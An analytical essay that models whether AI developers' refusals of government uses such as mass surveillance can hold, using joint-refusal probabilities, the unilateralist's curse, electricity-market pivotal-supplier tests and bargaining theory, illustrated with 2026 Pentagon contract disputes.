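Suppose that on December 3, 2026, Anthropic cuts an agency off from a use that needs a model as good as Fable 5.2. The agency already has the model running and can afford it, so the second term is zero. No closed developer is willing to supply a replacement, but the agency will accept any open-weight model. Raschka finds that major open-weight releases have typically been two to six months behind at launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about 0.8 months before the cutoff, so at that pace an equally good open-weight model would arrive 1.2 to 5.2 months after the cutoff. If integration takes another three months, L is about four to eight months. If an existing open model were good enough, L would be only the three months of integration.

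When an operation needs increasingly capable models, matching today's model doesn't end the disadvantage, because the opponent may have a better one by then. The analyst should then set L to the part of the remaining operation during which the refusing developer is likely to stay ahead. The monthly loss, m, should cover only the harm from using a model a few months behind. For a two-year cyber campaign, L could be 24 months even if the willing supplier is never more than seven months behind.

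## Why one willing developer defeats refusal by all the others

In the last example, the agency had to wait for an open-weight model because no closed developer would sell it a replacement. Refusal by every closed developer becomes less likely as more of them have a good enough model. A government needs only one supplier with such a model and enough capacity, so the outcome depends on the least reluctant developer that qualifies. If five developers refuse and a sixth accepts, the government can go ahead.

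### The chance that every developer refuses

Suppose N developers clear the bar, and each refuses with probability r, independently of the rest. The chance that they all refuse is:

P(all refuse) = r^N

| Each developer's chance of refusing (r) | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 6 | Largest N at which joint refusal is at least an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 3 |
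| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 6 |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln r, rounded down. With six developers, each 80% likely to refuse, the government has a 74% chance of finding a supplier. For the seven developers at the low bar to have an even chance of all refusing, each would have to be about 91% likely to refuse.

N includes the developer whose refusal started the dispute. Once that developer has refused, the chance that all the others also refuse is r^(N−1). With three developers and r at 0.8, that chance is 0.64.

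If the developers differ, the analyst multiplies their separate probabilities of refusing. Suppose five developers are each 95% likely to refuse and a sixth is only 5% likely to. The average is 80%, but the chance that all six refuse is about 4%, compared with 26% if each were 80% likely to refuse. For a given average, any difference between developers lowers the chance that they all refuse, and that chance can never exceed the least reluctant developer's probability of refusing.

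Refusals also have to last. If each of six developers has a 1% chance of giving way in any month, the chance that all six hold out for a year is just under half. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the pledge in February 2025 and signed a classified contract with the Pentagon 14 months later.

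Nobody can measure r directly, and public signals can mislead. In late February 2026, Transformer relayed reports that Google was "close" to accepting the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI was "not close". OpenAI signed within days, and Google signed two months later.

### What moves refusals together or apart

Developers don't decide independently, because some of the same pressures act on all of them. Suppose public anger about surveillance is strong half the time and weak the other half. When it is strong, each developer refuses with probability 0.98, and when it is weak, with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.80, but for six developers the chance of joint refusal is now:

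½ × 0.98^6 + ½ × 0.62^6 ≈ ½ × 0.886 + ½ × 0.057 ≈ 0.47

The 47% chance that all six developers refuse is well above the 26% for independent developers. But joint refusal is 89% likely when public anger is strong and 6% likely when it is weak, so an analyst who can tell how angry the public is should use one of those figures instead of 47%. In this example, one developer's refusal is also evidence that the others will refuse. After the first refuses, the chance that the other five will too is 59%, compared with 33% if they were independent.

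Staff opinion can push several developers toward refusing at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported in March that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed the same open letter against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting, and that employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A law against such uses would be stronger than staff or public opinion because it would bind every developer and the government. Shared pressure can also push developers toward accepting. After the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, every other developer knew how the government might respond to a refusal. Nolan notes that Google could defend its deal by pointing to the legal and business risks of refusing.

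A joint refusal is hard to sustain because each developer that refuses leaves more of the work, and a stronger bargaining position, to whoever accepts. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). During the dispute, the Pentagon's talks about putting ChatGPT on classified systems sped up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

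Suppose a government approaches six developers in turn. The first has an 80% chance of refusing, and each refusal makes the next developer five percentage points less likely to refuse. The chance that all six refuse is then 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.55, or about 9%, compared with 26% if each independently had an 80% chance of refusing. The true figure would be above 26% only if the shared pressures to refuse outweigh the reward for accepting when others have refused.

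### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

Economists analyze cases like this using the theory of public goods, which benefit a whole group, including members who did nothing to provide them. Usually the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. For a best-shot good, it is the largest single contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough. For a weakest-link good, it is the smallest contribution, as when each household maintains a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

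What the government can do with AI depends on the best model it can get from a willing supplier, so AI supply is best-shot from its side. The same supply is weakest-link for the people a refusal would protect, because their safety depends on the most permissive capable developer.

In theory, people free ride most on best-shot goods, where they can leave the work to somebody else, and least on weakest-link goods, where anyone who slacks spoils the result for everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this. Joint refusal resembles a weakest-link good because one developer that gives in ruins it for all, but that developer lacks the usual incentive to hold out. A household that neglects its stretch of a flood wall gets flooded along with its neighbors, whereas a developer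 that gives in gets a contract, and other people bear the surveillance.

Even executives who want to protect those people have a reason to give in if they expect another capable developer to do so. By refusing, they would lose the contract and protect nobody. Joint refusal therefore depends on what each developer expects of the others, and the government can try to influence those expectations. Transformer reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had said OpenAI and Google agreed in principle to the department's terms, though neither had signed at the time.

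Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyze a contest in which the attackers need only one strong effort and the defenders are as strong as their weakest member. In equilibrium only one attacker makes an effort, possibly one with less to gain from winning, and the others free ride. This fits the idea that one willing developer is enough to defeat the others' refusal. The model doesn't explain why several companies signed with the Pentagon in 2026, probably because its attackers share a common victory, while each supplier earns its own revenue.

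### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, arrive at the same formula without assuming that anyone is greedy. In their model, each of N agents can take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it serves the common good. Nobody knows the action's true value. Each agent sees that value plus a random error, and acts if the resulting estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful, each agent has some probability p of wrongly going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is:

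P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the same as r above. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 0.16. With only four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The group acts too often because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. By the same logic, a harmful surveillance contract could easily find a supplier even if every developer sincerely tried to serve the public.

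The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should be slower to act alone. An agent might act only if it expects most of those able to act to approve, or it might require a larger expected benefit. In one version of the model, the best threshold for that benefit rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four.

Several of the model's conditions don't hold for AI contracts:

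- The agents in the model care only about the common good. Developers also want revenue and fear retaliation, and both make acceptance more likely.
- The agents' errors are independent, whereas developers hear from overlapping groups of staff, customers and critics.
- The action has the same value whoever takes it. But if OpenAI's own safety software really does block mass surveillance, a contract with OpenAI does less harm than one with a developer that has no such software.
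- The model has no buyer. The Pentagon can approach developers one at a time, reward those that accept and punish those that refuse.

The curse also applies only if the action is harmful. If a ministry wants a model to give earlier flood warnings, it is good that one willing developer is enough. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block a project, so good projects fail too often. A government that depends on one AI company has this problem, because that company can block a useful project by mistakenly refusing. When there are many capable developers, the greater danger is that one of them mistakenly agrees to a harmful project.

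Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity doesn't have a clearly good record. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend acting alone. The principle is also awkward to apply to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. By May 2026 most of the capable American developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so a vote among them would have gone against Anthropic. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a vote by everyone affected, which in this case would include anyone the surveillance might affect and could have gone the other way.

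### Altman's prediction

On March 3, 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", in remarks that Tillipman quotes. Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI even if the company's safety software annoyed it. The government might indeed tolerate some restrictions from a developer whose models are far ahead, but less so if a compliant competitor is close behind.

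The prediction was fairly safe because xAI had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. But Axios had reported a few days earlier that people did not see xAI's model, Grok, as a full alternative to Claude. A willing developer defeats a refusal only for uses where its model is good enough. Grok may have been good enough to sort purchased records but not to plan a military operation.

The prediction also suited OpenAI, since it made signing look like the responsible choice. It could be partly self-fulfilling, because if executives at every developer believe that someone else will accept, they have less reason to refuse.

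Google, a stronger competitor than xAI, soon agreed to terms that look looser than OpenAI's. The contract says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found no such requirement in the public parts of OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI has published less of its contract than Google has. If Bullock is right, OpenAI's limits constrain the Pentagon only in work that Google's models can't do.

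### Whether refusal can spread as a norm

The formula treats r as fixed, but one company's refusal may make others more likely to refuse. It can show them that a company can survive refusing and give their employees an example to cite. If this raised r from 0.8 to 0.95 for each of six developers, the chance that all six refuse would rise from 26% to 74%.

Professional norms have stopped risky work before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference the next February, where scientists settled on guidelines for resuming the work. But it only had to hold for less than a year, and no government was pressing the scientists to break it.

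Employees can successfully oppose a military contract, as they did at Google. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Several resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

In a 2026 open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to join in rejecting the Pentagon's demands over mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The letter accused the government of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) covered it on February 27, and nearly a thousand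 by the time of TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Joint refusal looked possible for a few hours. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and OPB observed that this could make Anthropic harder to replace. But OpenAI announced its own deal the same night.

On March 2, Altman announced amendments to OpenAI's terms, which Tillipman attributes to public backlash, including the employees' letter and a user boycott. Under the new wording, OpenAI's systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, need a new agreement to use them. But Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may leave room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental to another task.

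OpenAI has kept some public commitment to these limits. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the company had written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work. OpenAI also hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that month. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the hire as part of a trend toward defense projects. The company seems to want more military work with some limits attached, which is a weaker norm than refusal.

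Some people at OpenAI hoped this weaker norm would spread. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports Altman saying that the company had negotiated for the government to offer similar terms to every other lab. An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, wanted the industry to test for and report the risk of mass surveillance as it does for biological weapons. Google's looser contract is evidence that OpenAI's terms did not become the industry's minimum.

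Google's employees had less influence than in 2018. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on April 27 that hundreds of them had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed a deal to allow its AI in such work that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Google could also say that its competitors had already accepted, an argument it didn't have in 2018. In May, DeepMind staff turned to unionizing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

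Governments can also write contracts that guard against this kind of pressure. Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, bars them from stopping service because of a boycott or denying it to particular government bodies, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. A company that signs such a contract can't easily refuse later, even if its staff and customers change its executives' minds.

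After OpenAI's deal, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day and Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Yet ChatGPT's daily US users were down only 2% on the week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calls the boycott a rounding error in OpenAI's business and notes that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the dispute.

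Anthropic, meanwhile, gained customers. Its free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paying subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, according to Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*. By May investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The refusal doesn't explain most of these gains, because Anthropic also had some of the best models. Still, other executives now have an example of a company that refused the Pentagon and prospered.

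Google's deal drew less attention than OpenAI's. A Google researcher suspected the company was counting on people having moved on. If public anger is strongest against the first company to accept and then fades, it does little to deter the next.

A norm also has to influence the developer most willing to sell. The open letter came from employees of Google and OpenAI, after xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. In the earlier example of five reluctant developers and one willing one, the chance of joint refusal is 3.9%. Raising each reluctant developer's chance of refusing from 95% to 99% increases that only to 4.8%, while raising the willing developer's chance from 5% to 50% increases it to 39%.

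## Testing whether one developer is pivotal

One willing developer makes the others' refusal ineffective only if it can handle all the work. A company may have a good enough model but lack the computing capacity to run it at the scale a government wants. The government then needs a company that refused, at least for part of the work.

Electricity regulators face a similar problem when a power company holds back supply. They adopted a test for this because the usual measures of market concentration repeatedly failed to detect it.

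### What the concentration index leaves out

The most common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + s_N²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the index, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Five firms with 20% each score 5 × 20² = 2,000, an example from the *Order on Rehearing and Modifying Interim Generation Market Power Analysis* (2004) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States. N firms with equal shares score 10,000 / N, so the seven developers at the low bar would score about 1,430 if they were equally large, and the three at the high bar about 3,330.

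Shares are rarely equal. Suppose developers A, B and C have 120, 80 and 60 units of computing capacity. Their shares of the total are about 46%, 31% and 23%, and the HHI is about 3,600.

The argument for using shares comes from a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce. The Market Surveillance Administrator's *Measuring Generator Market Power* (2012), from the agency that monitors Alberta's electricity market, gives the result:

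(price − marginal cost) / price = firm's market share / price elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. In this model a firm with a larger share can charge a larger markup. But the HHI doesn't measure how much customers need or how much more the other firms could supply.

In *Modelling EU Electricity Market Competition Using the Residual Supply Index*, Swinand, Scully and colleagues describe two power companies with 500 megawatts of capacity each and similar costs. The HHI is 5,000 at all hours, but each company's power over the price changes with demand. When demand is below 500 megawatts, either company could serve the whole market, so each has to undercut the other. Above that, customers need both companies, and either one can charge a very high price and still sell some power.

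Market shares are even less informative about AI. ChatGPT has far more mobile users than Claude, but a ministry can't tell from that whether it could replace one with the other. Shares of sales are especially misleading when a seller withholds its product. The Market Surveillance Administrator notes that when a large electricity firm holds back output, it sells less, so the market looks less concentrated just as the firm is using its power. Similarly, a developer that refuses a government sells it nothing, so it would look unimportant in a table of that government's suppliers.

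### The pivotal supplier test

Electricity is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack (2002), in *The Model of Pivotal Oligopoly Applied to Electricity Markets*, add that households pay a fixed retail price, so they have no reason to use less when power is scarce. If demand exceeds supply, the system fails for everyone.

A small supplier can be indispensable. Suppose all the power stations in a region can produce 100 units and demand is 95. A company with only 6% of the capacity could cause a blackout by switching off its plants, because the others can produce only 94 units.

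Such a company is a pivotal supplier. If P_S is total capacity, P_D is demand and P_i is the capacity of company i, the company is pivotal when its capacity exceeds the surplus:

P_i > P_S − P_D

The residual supply index (RSI) turns this yes-or-no test into a number. It is the supply left when one supplier is removed, divided by demand:

RSI = (P_S − P_i) / P_D

A supplier is pivotal when its residual supply index (RSI) is below 1. In the example the index is 94 / 95, or about 0.99, so the other suppliers fall about 1% short of demand. Swinand and colleagues credit the index to Anjali Sheffrin, an economist at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid. When FERC introduced a similar test in November 2001, CAISO replied that its analysts had been using the RSI for four years.

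The index also predicts prices. Swinand and colleagues compared it with hourly markups over cost in Germany, Spain, Britain and the Netherlands between 2003 and 2005. For all eleven companies they list, markups were higher when the index was lower, and the index alone explained between 11% and 36% of the variation in markups. In *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets*, Newbery (2008) finds the index most useful where there is one dominant supplier or several of equal size. The leading AI developers fit neither case, which is a reason for some caution in applying the index to them.

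### Removing several suppliers at once

Two companies may be indispensable together even if the market could do without either one alone. To test for this, subtract the capacity of the n largest suppliers:

RSI_n = (P_S − capacity of the n largest suppliers) / P_D

If the result is below 1, those suppliers are jointly pivotal.

Generators can raise prices without conspiring. Perekhodtsev and colleagues model generators that each independently choose to bid either at cost or at the highest price the rules allow. In one example, three generators have 100 megawatts each and demand is 190. Any two can supply 200, so no single generator is pivotal and the RSI is about 1.05. But any two are jointly pivotal, because the third can supply only 100. If two bid high, the market price rises to the cap and they share the remaining 90 megawatts. A generator that bids high alone sells nothing. In the model's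 equilibrium, each generator bids high about 71% of the time, and the price hits the cap about 80% of the time.

This result doesn't carry over fully to AI, because developers have less reason to withhold together than generators do. Generators that withhold together earn a higher price on what they still sell, while developers that do so earn nothing from the government unless it later accepts their terms.

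### The thresholds regulators chose

In the 1990s, FERC let a company charge market prices if its share of capacity in each relevant market was no more than about 20%. In 2001, FERC instead tested whether the company was pivotal at annual peak demand. It applied this test to three large utilities, AEP, Entergy and Southern, and all three failed in their home areas.

The utilities objected that the test counted power stations they needed for their own retail customers. In April 2004, FERC replaced the test with two screens that count only uncommitted capacity, meaning what a company has left after serving those customers, keeping the required reserves and honoring long-term contracts. A company fails the first screen if it is pivotal at the annual peak, and the second if it has 20% or more of the uncommitted capacity in any season.

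FERC kept the pivotal screen to find companies that could raise prices alone when supply is tight. It kept the share screen to find companies that dominate the market the rest of the year, or that are large enough to make coordination with other sellers easier. A company that fails either screen is only presumed to have market power, and it can rebut that presumption with a more detailed study.

| Measure | Threshold | Who used it, and for what |
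|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,800 | US antitrust authorities in 1997, to define a concentrated market |
| HHI | 2,500 | FERC, in the detailed study: a lower score helps to clear a company |
| Market share | 20% | FERC, in its share screen |
| RSI, one supplier removed | 1 | The standard line for a pivotal supplier |
| RSI, three suppliers removed | 1 | CAISO, in its automated test for local market power |

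The RSI threshold has a physical basis, because below 1 some demand goes unmet if the supplier withdraws. The other thresholds are matters of judgment. FERC defended the 20% threshold by citing the Justice Department's 1984 merger guidelines, and it based the 2,500 threshold on the department's advice on oil pipelines.

### Markets that looked competitive

In *Mitigating Market Power in Deregulated Electricity Markets*, Blumsack and Lave applied both approaches to three US markets. The HHI was 664 in California, 637 in New York and 1,160 in PJM, the grid that serves Pennsylvania and neighboring states. All three scores are well below 1,800, so a regulator relying on them would have expected healthy competition. Blumsack and Lave then calculated how often small groups of companies were pivotal between June 2000 and June 2001, and concluded that all three markets were far less competitive than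 the scores implied. The table gives their figures for two of the markets.

| Companies in the group | California: share of hours pivotal | PJM: share of hours pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 1% |
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 59% | 18% |
| 6 | 93% | 69% |

The HHI even ranks these two markets in the wrong order. California's HHI was little more than half of PJM's, yet three companies could have set the price in 39% of hours in California and only 6% in PJM. The period covers California's power crisis, when supply was unusually tight, but the HHI doesn't measure how tight supply is. The PJM figures are too high because they ignore power that companies had already sold under long-term contracts, so the true difference was probably larger.

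In Alberta, the company that was most often pivotal had only about 15% of the province's capacity. The Market Surveillance Administrator found that demand couldn't be met without this company in 64% of hours in the first half of 2012. But some of that power was hard to withhold, for example because a plant had to run to supply a factory with steam or couldn't easily drop below a minimum output. When the agency left out power that companies offered at a price of zero, which is mostly power of this kind, the company was pivotal in 2.7% of hours.

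The same correction applies to AI, because a developer is pivotal only through what it can withhold. It cannot withhold open-weight models the government has already downloaded. If a closed model runs on the government's own servers, the developer may be able to withhold updates and support but not use of the current version.

California's later experience shows how much the test's result depends on its inputs. CAISO's market monitor had counted about 325 uncompetitive hours in 2017 and projected about 500 for 2018. CAISO (2019) then did its own count for 2018 and found 55, or 0.6% of the year. In those hours, the market could not have met demand without its three largest suppliers. The count fell to 20 hours when CAISO removed only the two largest suppliers, and to 6 when it removed only the largest.

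Most of the gap between 500 and 55 hours came from different definitions of supply. The monitor counted only the power that plants could deliver given the schedule the market had already set. CAISO counted everything on offer, because the market could have chosen another schedule, and it also included purely financial offers. CAISO ran 25 combinations of supply and demand assumptions, and the share of hours found uncompetitive ranged from none to almost all. Adding the power lost in transmission alone raised the count from 41 hours to 55.

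Suppliers could have raised prices in the 55 hours counted, but CAISO did not examine whether they did. It still went on to propose a consultation on curbing market power across its whole system. Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2019) advised on that consultation.

A pivotal supplier may have no reason to use its power if it has already sold most of its output at a fixed price, because it then gains little by driving up the market price. *How Do Firms Exercise Unilateral Market Power?* (McRae and Wolak, 2009) found this among New Zealand's four large electricity suppliers. Similarly, the test can show that an AI developer's refusal would matter, but not that the developer will refuse.

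### Adapting the test to AI

For AI, the test should count only developers whose models clear the capability bar and who are willing to supply the government on its terms. The index for developer A is:

RSI_A = spare capacity of all other willing developers that clear the bar / government's demand

Both quantities need the same unit, such as tokens a day at the speed the job requires. Spare capacity, which corresponds to FERC's uncommitted capacity, is what a developer could supply to the government without breaking its promises to other customers.

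Suppose the government's demand is 100, and developers A, B and C have spare capacities of 120, 80 and 60. A refuses to supply the government. The table also gives the HHI for the developers that meet the threshold.

| Case | Who can replace A | RSI for A | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three clear the bar, and B and C are willing | B and C | (80 + 60) / 100 = 1.4 | 3,600 |
| The bar excludes C | B | 80 / 100 = 0.8 | 5,200 |
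| The bar excludes C, and B also refuses | Nobody | 0 / 100 = 0 | 5,200 |

In the first case, B and C can do the whole job with capacity to spare, so A's refusal doesn't constrain the government. In the second, A is pivotal because B can do only four fifths of the work. In the third, the government can't do any of it without A or B. The HHI is the same in the second and third cases because it doesn't measure whether a developer is willing to sell.

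A's own capacity of 120 doesn't enter its index. It affects only what the government would gain if A agreed, because A could do the whole job alone, whereas B and C could not.

The index depends on demand as much as on supply. If the government's demand doubles to 200, the index in the first case falls from 1.4 to 0.7, and A becomes pivotal even though no developer has changed its position or its model. A refusal that fails to stop a pilot project in one city might therefore limit a national program.

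Capacity limits also create exceptions to the rule that a refusal fails unless every capable developer joins it. In the first case, two refusals leave the government short if A is one of them, because C alone can do only 60% of the work and B alone only 80%. If B and C refuse but A accepts, the index is 120 / 100 = 1.2 and the government gets everything it wants. Employees or campaigners seeking an effective joint refusal therefore need to know which developers have the most spare capacity, as well as which are most likely to sell.

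An outside analyst will rarely know a developer's spare capacity and may have to guess whether the developer is willing. The range of CAISO's results is a good reason not to rely on one set of guesses. The analyst should calculate the index with high and low figures for capacity and demand, and with and without each doubtful developer. If A is pivotal in every version, the finding is fairly safe. If A is pivotal only when C narrowly fails to qualify, the analyst should say so.

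### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Power stations and AI models differ in ways that change how an analyst should read the index.

Copying software costs little, so a developer that needs more capacity can run another copy of its model on any suitable computers it can buy or rent, whereas a power company has to build a plant. B has a capacity of 80 today, but if it rents another 20 units, the index rises from 0.8 to 1 and A is no longer pivotal.

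A's refusal may even help B find those computers. The computers that would have run A's model are still there, and if a cloud company owns them, it can rent them to B. By contrast, when a power company withholds a plant, nobody else can use it. For open-weight models, the relevant computing capacity is whatever the government owns or can rent.

An index between 0 and 1 is therefore likely to be temporary in AI, unless computers are very scarce. The index stays at 0, however many computers are available, until a willing developer meets the bar. It can then rise above 1 as fast as that developer can get computers. For most uses, the bar and the developers' willingness will matter more than capacity.

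The exceptions are enormous uses, such as Dwarkesh Patel's camera system, for which the willing developers might well lack enough spare computing power.

**Governments can claim priority.** A developer with little spare capacity may have much more total capacity, and a government can try to get served before other customers by paying more or by using a law such as the Defense Production Act. Suppose B has 300 units in total and uses 220 for other customers. If the government can claim all 300, the index in the second case rises from 0.8 to 3, and B's other customers bear the shortage.

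The analyst should therefore calculate the index with spare capacity and again with total capacity. A developer that is pivotal only when measured by spare capacity can delay a government that is unwilling to disrupt other customers, but probably not one that treats the matter as an emergency. Claiming priority over B's computers doesn't help the government if B's model is too weak. If the government claims priority over A, the company that refused, it is coercing a supplier rather than switching to another.

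**Demand can wait.** In electricity, a shortfall of 1% can black out a region. In AI, an index of 0.8 usually means that the government gets 80% of what it wanted, or gets all of it later. Suppose a ministry needs 100 units of capacity to finish its profiles of ten million residents in 12 months. With 80 units, the job takes longer:

months needed = planned months / RSI = 12 / 0.8 = 15

A's refusal then causes a three-month delay, which is the lag, L, if B can start at once. If B adds capacity along the way, the delay is shorter. The ministry could also begin with the eight million residents who interest it most and finish them on the original schedule. The refusal would then protect only the other two million, and only for three months.

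Work that has to happen live is more like electricity. A system that follows people through a city as they move can't catch up next month, so the analyst should measure demand at the busiest hour, as FERC does. But the government can reduce even live demand if it accepts less thorough surveillance. Suppose Patel's cameras need 864 trillion tokens a day when the system checks each one every ten seconds, and the willing developers can spare 216 trillion. The index is then 0.25, but it rises to 1 if the system checks each camera every 40 seconds. The residents would still be under surveillance, though someone could evade it more easily.

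Reducing demand works in electricity markets too, but it is harder there. Blumsack and Lave calculate that California would have had to cut demand by about 12% during its electricity crisis to ensure that no single company was pivotal. A government that can postpone or scale back its work may be able to cut its demand for AI by much more.

**Quality varies.** Megawatts are interchangeable, but models differ in how well they do a job and how much computing they need to do it. The capability bar is a crude measure because it treats every model above it as equally good. A weaker model might clear the bar only by attempting each task several times and checking its own answers, which takes more computing. If C's model needs twice as much computing per profile as the others, its 60 units do the work of 30, and the index in the first case falls from 1.4 to 1.1. If it needs four times as much, its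 60 units do the work of 15, and the index falls to 0.95, which makes A pivotal.

This adjustment accounts for the extra computing but not for differences in the results. If B's profiles contain more mistakes than A's would have, the government can meet its whole demand and still be worse off without A. An index above 1 therefore means that the government can go ahead without A, but not that it loses nothing by switching.

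## How much bargaining power a hard-to-replace developer has

Developer A can ask for a higher price or a restriction even if it isn't pivotal, as long as the government would lose something by switching to B. How much A can get depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets without a deal.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

The usual starting point is a theory that the mathematician John Nash set out in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considers two people who could both gain from an agreement, and asks how much each should expect to get. The answer has to meet three conditions. The two never settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. If they lose options they wouldn't have chosen anyway, the deal stays the same. Nash proves that the only deal that meets all three conditions is the one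 that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

Suppose A's model is worth 100 to the ministry, A can supply it at no extra cost, and neither side has an alternative. At a price p, the ministry gains 100 − p and A gains p. The product of these gains is 2,400 at a price of 60 and peaks at 2,500 at a price of 50, so Nash's solution splits the value evenly. It gives both sides the same gain whenever they can pay each other in money.

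Outside options change the price. If V is what the model is worth to the ministry, g is the ministry's outside option and d is the developer's, the formula becomes:

price = (V − g + d) / 2

Say the ministry has an older system worth 40 to it, and A could use the same computers to earn 30 from other customers. The price is then (100 − 40 + 30) / 2 = 45. The ministry ends up with 55 and A with 45, and each is 15 better off than without a deal.

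Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, object that economists often apply Nash's solution this way without asking whether anyone would use the outside option. In their analysis, an outside option matters only if one side would actually leave. An even split gives the ministry 50, so it wouldn't go back to a system worth 40, and the price stays at 50. If the outside option were worth 80, the ministry would leave unless it kept at least 80, so A could get at most 20. This prediction did well in their experiment. A long list of approved vendors therefore improves a government's terms only if at least one of them is good enough to make leaving worthwhile.

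### What a second seller does

Nash's 1950 theory covers only two parties. For more than two, economists can use cooperative game theory, which starts from what each possible group could gain by dealing only among its members. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains the theory's two main concepts, the core and the Shapley value.

The core is the set of ways to divide the value of a deal that no group could improve on by walking away and dealing among themselves. Suppose one ministry wants a job worth 1, and n developers have identical models, any of which could do the whole job. If there is only one developer, every price from 0 to 1 is in the core, because neither side can get anything alone. If there are two or more and the ministry pays A 0.3, B can offer 0.2, which leaves both B and the ministry better off. A rival could undercut any other price above zero in the same way, so the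 ministry gets the full value of the job.

The Shapley value gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. A developer contributes 1 only if the ministry arrives first and that developer comes next. If it came earlier there would be no buyer, and if it came later another developer would already be there. The ministry comes first with probability 1/(n + 1), and a particular developer comes next with probability 1/n. This gives:

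each developer's share = 1 / (n(n + 1))

ministry's share = n / (n + 1)

| Identical developers willing to sell (n) | Ministry's share, core | Ministry's share, Shapley value | Each developer's share, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
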